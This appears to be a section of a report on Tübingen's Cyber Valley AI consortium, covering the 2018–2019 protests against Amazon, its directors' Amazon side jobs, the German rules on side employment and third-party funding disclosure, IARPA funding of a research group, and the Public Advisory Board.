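Amazon and the Max Planck Society had announced the main sums and the directors' roles in 2017, and critics quoted the sums from those announcements. The terms of cooperation were harder to find out. In 2021, DFG-VK complained that the Cyber Valley contracts were still secret despite promises to the contrary, so people could only guess at the terms. The secrecy weakened DFG-VK's own case, because it could not show that the contracts gave companies improper influence. But it also meant that the consortium was asking for trust from people who could not check the contracts.

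### How far the critics attacked the directors' Amazon jobs

Dominik Wetzel, a journalist and student at the University of Tübingen, wrote about Amazon for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018) shortly after the occupation began. He listed what Amazon was paying Cyber Valley and MPI-IS, and named Schölkopf as one of the people responsible for the Tübingen plans. Citing the technology website golem.de, he also reported that Amazon had bought Black's start-up Body Labs for $50–100 million. But he did not mention that either man worked for Amazon. Most of his article is about the company's treatment of its workers, its face-recognition software and its contracts with American intelligence and the military.

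In their later article, Marischka and Wetzel mention only in passing that Schölkopf is an "Amazon Scholar". Their description of the general model behind places like Cyber Valley is more relevant. Its planners, they write, want to bring scientists and entrepreneurs together in one place, and ideally want them to be the same people. They point to a new building in Tübingen where university scientists and the start-ups they founded had their offices together. Marischka and Wetzel, then, treat scientists' business ties as an intended result of the model and show little interest in individual cases.

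DFG-VK's *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen* (2021) contains the only direct attack on the two directors' pay. The peace society called the directors "bought-in scientists" on the payroll of both the German state and Amazon. The payroll claim is roughly accurate, but "bought-in" is the group's own judgement. The group gave no example of a research decision that Amazon's money had changed, and it made the charge in a single parenthesis in a text of several pages.

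Critics in Tübingen did not use some of the stronger objections. Marischka and Wetzel did not take up the American argument over dual affiliation in their articles, though it began the same summer as the Alliance's first rally. They also did not ask what a director's second job might mean for doctoral students, though the movement included many students. Perhaps the occupiers, who protested alongside students from other faculties, had little contact with the doctoral students at MPI-IS. Or they may have thought the companies mattered more than the two men.

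### Whether the occupiers made concrete demands

Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen and spokesperson of the Public Advisory Board that Cyber Valley set up after the protests, remembers the occupation as polite and cooperative. The occupiers moved their sleeping bags aside so she could give a lecture on discrimination by algorithms. In her opinion, they "did not formulate any concrete demands" and expressed only general concerns and fears about what AI would do to society.

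Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, however, cite a list of demands that the occupiers posted online on 1 December 2018, two days after they moved in. The occupiers wanted a share in the university's decisions, better core funding, a strong civil clause and more transparency about projects with third-party funding. Because the list dates from the time, it is better evidence than a memory more than seven years later. Ammicht Quinn herself goes on to mention calls for transparency and a "main demand" that Amazon should stay out of Tübingen.

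She may have meant that the university could not easily have met the demands, since she adds that there were "no concrete problems that were easy for the university to solve". This is true of some demands, because the state decides on core funding and the city council had to decide on Amazon's building. But the university could have published more about its own third-party projects without asking anyone except the funders, and given students a larger say in some of its decisions.

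In Universität Tübingen's *Kein Verdrängungswettbewerb durch Cyber Valley* (2018), published during the occupation, Engler accused opponents of spreading false figures about how many people the project would bring to the town. He may have been right about the figures, but his statement did not address any of the four demands on the list.

### The land vote and the end of the protests

In 2019 the protests increasingly targeted Amazon's building. The city owned the plot, so this was a decision the critics could hope to stop. Some shopkeepers put up posters against the company.

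Engler appealed to the council that autumn to let Amazon come. He said in Universität Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019) that a refusal would be a "devastating signal" to AI researchers far beyond Germany, and he asked councillors to keep Amazon's working conditions and taxes out of the decision. He was arguing from the university's own interests, because he was trying to attract several of up to 30 new professorships for leading AI researchers from abroad, but the head of a public university was now campaigning for a company's building. Marischka and Wetzel name the "unshakeable loyalty" of university representatives to Cyber Valley as one cause of the occupation, and the appeal can only have strengthened the impression of such loyalty.

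On 14 November 2019 the council approved the sale. Activists sang, shouted slogans and stood with a banner between Palmer and the councillors until police removed them. One read aloud from a German army paper that described the latest civilian research as a key to affordable military AI. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, the councillors were torn between distrust of Amazon and the prospect of jobs. Marischka and Wetzel report that a Green majority carried the vote. Although it criticised Amazon's business model, it argued that Cyber Valley could not gain the necessary international appeal without the company.

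The protests then largely died down. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik attribute this to the vote, which had removed the movement's concrete goal, and to the coronavirus lockdown a few months later. In December 2020 a court fined one activist €1,500 for trespassing at the council meeting, and two others withdrew their objections and paid their penalties. The Alliance rallied outside the town hall again in March 2021, this time over Cyber Valley's lack of transparency.

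## Rules, disclosure and the Public Advisory Board

The critics in Tübingen wanted to see contracts and structures. Some of this information was probably already on file, because scientists have to tell their employer about a second job and the state's universities have to keep a register of outside funding. But few people can see these records, and the rules on second jobs are largely separate from those on funding.

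### Permission for a second job

As directors, Schölkopf and Black came under the Max Planck Society's own rules. Under its guidelines on working with industry, the *Leitlinien für den Wissens- und Technologietransfer* (2013), a director who wants to advise a company applies to the Society's president. The institute's other directors and its administration must also know about the contract. The director must disclose all relevant facts, define the subject of the advice narrowly and state who holds stakes in the company if that could create a conflict of interest.

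The president must permit a director's side job unless it could harm the Society's interests. This is normally the case if the director's side jobs together take up more than a fifth of regular working time, or if the company might steer research at the institute in an unwanted way. The second ground is close to what the critics feared, but the president has to judge it in advance, largely from what the applicant tells him. The guidelines also limit side income to 40 percent of basic salary for staff below the rank of director, but set no such limit for directors.

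Black's published figures fit the one-fifth time limit, because he gave each side job 20 percent of his time and held them one after another. Outsiders can't check whether Schölkopf's Amazon job fits it, because he has not published his hours. The guidelines are also written with advisers in mind, and a part-time vice president is arguably more than an adviser. Presumably the same procedure applied, though, since the limit covers side jobs of every kind.

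The guidelines are fairly strict about ideas and publications. A scientist may not sign away intellectual property without involving the Society, or agree to suppress or improperly delay papers from the main job. This settles who owns an invention made at the institute. It is less help when a director works on causality for both Amazon and MPI-IS and has an idea that can't clearly be traced to either job.

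Extra rules apply to start-ups that grow out of an institute. The Society's scientists may advise them with permission but should not normally help manage them, and nobody should have employment contracts with both the Society and a start-up at the same time. A title such as chief scientist, which Black held at Meshcapade, could describe an adviser or an employee. The contract would show which, but the public, unlike the Society, can't ask for it.

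The main weakness is that the people who receive the information have interests of their own. Stratmann, the president when both Amazon jobs began, had welcomed the company to Cyber Valley in the same announcement. The institute's directors were well placed to notice problems, but two of them held the Amazon jobs. The guidelines do not require anyone to publish a permission. They date from four years before the Amazon jobs, and the Society may have revised them since.

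Professors at the state's universities come under civil-service law. *Handreichung zum Nebentätigkeitsrecht im Hochschulbereich* (Thiel and Licht, 2023) sets out how the science ministry wants universities to apply it. As under the Society's rules, professors need permission before they start, and they have a right to it unless the law gives a ground for refusal. Most professors have no fixed hours, so the limit is one "individual working day" a week, averaged over the year, or 48 days in total, including any weekends and holidays spent on the side job. Someone who normally works twelve-hour days can give a company more time than a colleague who works eight.

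The limit is higher for part-time professors, and universities can allow more in special cases if they give detailed reasons. So a larger share, such as the 30 percent that Thomas Brox of Freiburg gave Amazon, is not in itself a breach. State law also allows a "shared professorship", in which the chair takes up less than half of a scientist's time and the outside job is the main one. This is close to the model LeCun defended in 2018.

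Professors applying for permission to take a side job must name the company and state how long the job will last, how many hours it will take and what it will probably pay. They must also list their other side jobs and say whether they want to use university staff or equipment. They must provide this information even if they owe a client confidentiality, but the university must then keep it confidential too. Permission lasts for five years at most, and professors report on their side jobs every year.

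High pay is not a reason to refuse permission, but Thiel and Licht treat it as a possible warning sign that the professor has understated the hours or that the company is paying for favours. One of their examples is a professor who gives preferential treatment to students employed by the same company. They also distinguish independent experts, who are responsible for the conclusions of their reports, from consultants, who owe loyalty to the client. Divided loyalty is therefore a normal part of the work that universities approve, and they have to decide in each case whether it interferes with the professor's main job.

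Under the guidance, a university with a civil clause, such as Tübingen, may have grounds to refuse a professor permission to consult for an arms manufacturer. A stronger clause, like the one the occupiers demanded, might therefore have restricted professors' second jobs as well as their research projects.

The guidance also rules out side jobs within a cooperation between a university and a company, because work under the agreement counts as part of the main job. A professor who wants to do other work for the same company must keep it clearly separate from the cooperation. The Max Planck Society's 2022 agreement with Amazon, by contrast, offered part-time jobs as part of the cooperation. The state's guidance does not bind the Society, so its directors can face different rules from university professors working with the same company. The Society's own guidelines allow advisory jobs alongside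 research contracts if the scientist follows the usual procedure.

### The register of third-party funding

Section 41a of the current state university act (Land Baden-Württemberg, 2025) requires every university to keep a register of research projects with third-party funding. Each entry describes the project and names its leaders, the professors involved and the funders, with the amount and duration. It must also record any secrecy agreement or limit on publication, and the topics of doctoral theses written in cooperation with companies. This information is close to what the occupiers wanted to know about such projects.

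However, they would have had trouble obtaining it. Members of the university can look up mainly publicly funded projects. For company-funded projects, the senate, or at least a quarter of its members, has to ask the university's leadership, which decides what to release. The leadership must withhold trade secrets and anything that would endanger a patent application. If the scientists or the company may have a legitimate objection, the leadership gives them a month to comment and treats silence as a refusal of consent. A refusal does not always block the release, but those affected can challenge the decision, which may delay the release further.

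A student in Tübingen can look up a federal grant but needs the help of several senators to find out about one from Bosch. People outside the university have no right of access under this section. Every two years, the senate gets a general report with the number of privately funded projects, their total value and the number with secrecy agreements. The report would at least show whether such agreements are common.

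The current wording dates from the end of 2020, two years after the occupation. That autumn, the state government had named greater transparency at universities as one aim of its reform bill, Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung hochschulrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2020). Two gaps matter for the directors: the register does not include second jobs, and the section applies only to universities, so it does not cover Amazon's awards to MPI-IS.

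The Wissenschaftsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Verwaltungsvorschrift des Wissenschaftsministeriums zur Annahme und Verwendung von Mitteln Dritter* (2024) is the one set of rules that connects professors' company jobs with company funding. It runs until the end of 2028 and requires a professor to report an offer of company money, which only the university can accept. The professor must also declare any part in buying the company's products. But the university has to ask about a consulting contract or a board seat only if it already has concrete grounds for turning the money down.

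This seems backwards, because a professor's job with the funder might itself give the university such grounds. The university should know about the job from the permission procedure, but somebody would still have to compare the two files.

### What readers of papers can find out

In a paper, scientists normally acknowledge the organisations that paid for the research. A side job is not funding for the paper, so a scientist can list every grant correctly without mentioning the job. Readers learn of it only if the paper lists the company as a second affiliation or includes a separate disclosure statement.

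Under the state's guidance, professors may not use the university's name, address or logo in a second job without permission, so that nobody mistakes a consultant's advice for the university's. Academic papers raise the opposite problem, because a reader sees the university's name and may never learn that the professor also works for a company.

The Max Planck Society's guidelines require disclosure to the employer and do not mention disclosure to readers. Black discloses more than this on his staff page, where a reader can work out whether he was at Amazon when he wrote a particular paper. Readers can check the same thing for Schölkopf using the years in his CV. Outsiders do not know what conditions, if any, the Society attached to the two jobs.

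A disclosure on a personal page also reaches fewer people than one in the paper itself, because readers have to look for it, and it can change later. Black's page is meant to cover the preceding five years, and his Amazon job ended in December 2021, so under a strict reading he could remove it from the end of 2026, though he has kept older jobs on the page so far. The papers from those years will remain in use for much longer, and a statement printed in them would stay there.

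### The intelligence money in a Cyber Valley group

In the spring of 2020, critics discovered that Neuronal Intelligence, a Cyber Valley research group at the University of Tübingen, named a programme called MICrONS among its funders. The money came from IARPA, the joint research agency of the American intelligence services. Marischka (2020), in *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste*, traced the connection through public sources, mainly the researchers' websites and IARPA's presentation to applicants.

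The programme studied the part of the mouse brain that processes vision, in the hope of improving machine learning. The main award went to Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, which passed part of the work on to Tübingen. Fabian Sinz, who led the Cyber Valley group, had worked in the Houston laboratory before moving to Tübingen in 2018. Matthias Bethge, a professor at the University of Tübingen, had reported IARPA funding since 2015, and the university's research database listed the agency as a funder of his work.

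The funder's name was on public pages while protesters and the consortium argued about military research. In July 2018 a Cyber Valley spokesman told the local newspaper that the consortium had no projects heading in a military direction. Marischka considers such statements insincere at best, because he thinks leading figures in Cyber Valley very probably knew that Sinz's group would bring the IARPA project with it. He infers this from their close professional connections and has no document that proves it.

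The university replied that it had examined the project before the funding began and found it harmless, and that neither the military nor the intelligence services could make direct use of the results. Sinz called the work free basic research and said he could put everything he did on the internet. But IARPA had told applicants in 2014 that this was applied research for the intelligence services. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an agency may fund a neuroscientist's basic research on mouse vision as a long-term investment.

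An acknowledgement names the funder but does not show how free the researchers were. According to its own presentation, IARPA encouraged publication but normally wanted to see papers first and could object to them. Sinz's group stated on its website that it was free to decide what, when and where to publish, apart from its obligations under the grant proposal. The contract might have resolved the question.

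The same website listed an Amazon research award, also for modelling the visual system of mice. Marischka thinks the two funders' interests fitted together well and may even have been coordinated. The similar topics are weak evidence of coordination, since a group that studies mouse vision will seek funding for that work either way.

He also noticed that the website of the Houston-led project no longer listed two "related startups" whose founders included Tübingen members of the project. They had been listed until the first critical article appeared in April 2020, but were gone by 27 April. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an overdue update, but the earlier version would have been hard to prove without his screenshots.

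The case is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, because a few critics with internet access forced the university to explain itself. But they took about two years to notice the group's funding. Researchers routinely acknowledge third-party funding like this, so a second job would have been harder to find this way.

### The Public Advisory Board

In August 2019, following the protests, Cyber Valley announced a Public Advisory Board to look at ethical questions, calling it an "additional element of transparency" (Cyber Valley, 2019). The state's science minister, Theresia Bauer, appointed nine members, and a Tübingen city councillor was to join them. The nine included the ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn, a philosopher of technology, the founder of an AI start-up, a journalist and a student active in Fridays for Future. None of the nine came from the partner companies. One was an emeritus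 director of another Max Planck institute in Tübingen.

The Public Advisory Board reviewed applications to the Cyber Valley Research Fund, which held €5 million for four years. The companies paid into the fund, but the consortium's research groups proposed the projects. A separate Research Fund Board chose among them on the basis of scientific excellence. Its members came from politics, science and industry, and most were academics. Members of the advisory board could read every application, attend the meetings, ask for more information and express concerns, but they had no veto.

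Through the board, outsiders could see one stream of company money. The companies had less obvious influence over topics in this stream, since the scientists wrote the proposals. The board had no comparable role in Amazon's awards to MPI-IS or in the IARPA grant, which had come through Houston. Marischka complains that the board never raised the IARPA funding. Its members could have done so in public, but the review procedure did not bring the grant to them.

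The Green group on the city council had helped to initiate the board, but Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik note that the board would also have no insight into the companies' own research. The board could consider a causality project at MPI-IS if a Cyber Valley group applied to the fund for it, but not a similar project at Amazon's Tübingen laboratory, where Schölkopf was scientific adviser.

Both directors welcomed the board when it was founded. The announcement quotes Schölkopf as a director of MPI-IS and Black as the consortium's spokesman, but does not mention that they worked part-time for one of the companies paying into the fund. The consortium did not include second jobs in its description of the board's task, and Ammicht Quinn's account of the board's work does not mention them, so there is no sign that the board ever considered them.

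In Cyber Valley's 2026 retrospective, Ammicht Quinn writes that the board "did not expressly see itself as a moral control body" and wanted to point out that digital research should involve more disciplines. These modest aims are reasonable for a committee of volunteers and experts who meet over funding applications. But the consortium had presented the board as its answer to public mistrust, and much of that mistrust was about company influence, which more interdisciplinary research would not necessarily reduce.

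The board's current role is unclear. Cyber Valley still describes it as an independent committee that critically questions research projects, but Ammicht Quinn refers to reviewing proposals as one of its "initial responsibilities", which suggests that its work has changed. The original fund was due to run until about 2023, and the retrospective includes no recent cases.

### Schölkopf's seat on the UN panel

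The United Nations General Assembly has since elected Schölkopf to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the technology's opportunities and risks and report to governments every year. MPI-IS's announcement of the election described his posts and prizes at length but did not mention his years at Amazon.

The institute lists the selection criteria for members as expertise in AI, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with consideration for governments' nominations. It does not mention conflict-of-interest rules or a declaration by Schölkopf. His Amazon job ended in 2023, before the panel existed, so a form covering only current employers would not include it. A form covering the past five years, as Black's staff page does, would include it until 2028. Shares would need a separate question, because a scientist can keep them long after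 leaving the company.
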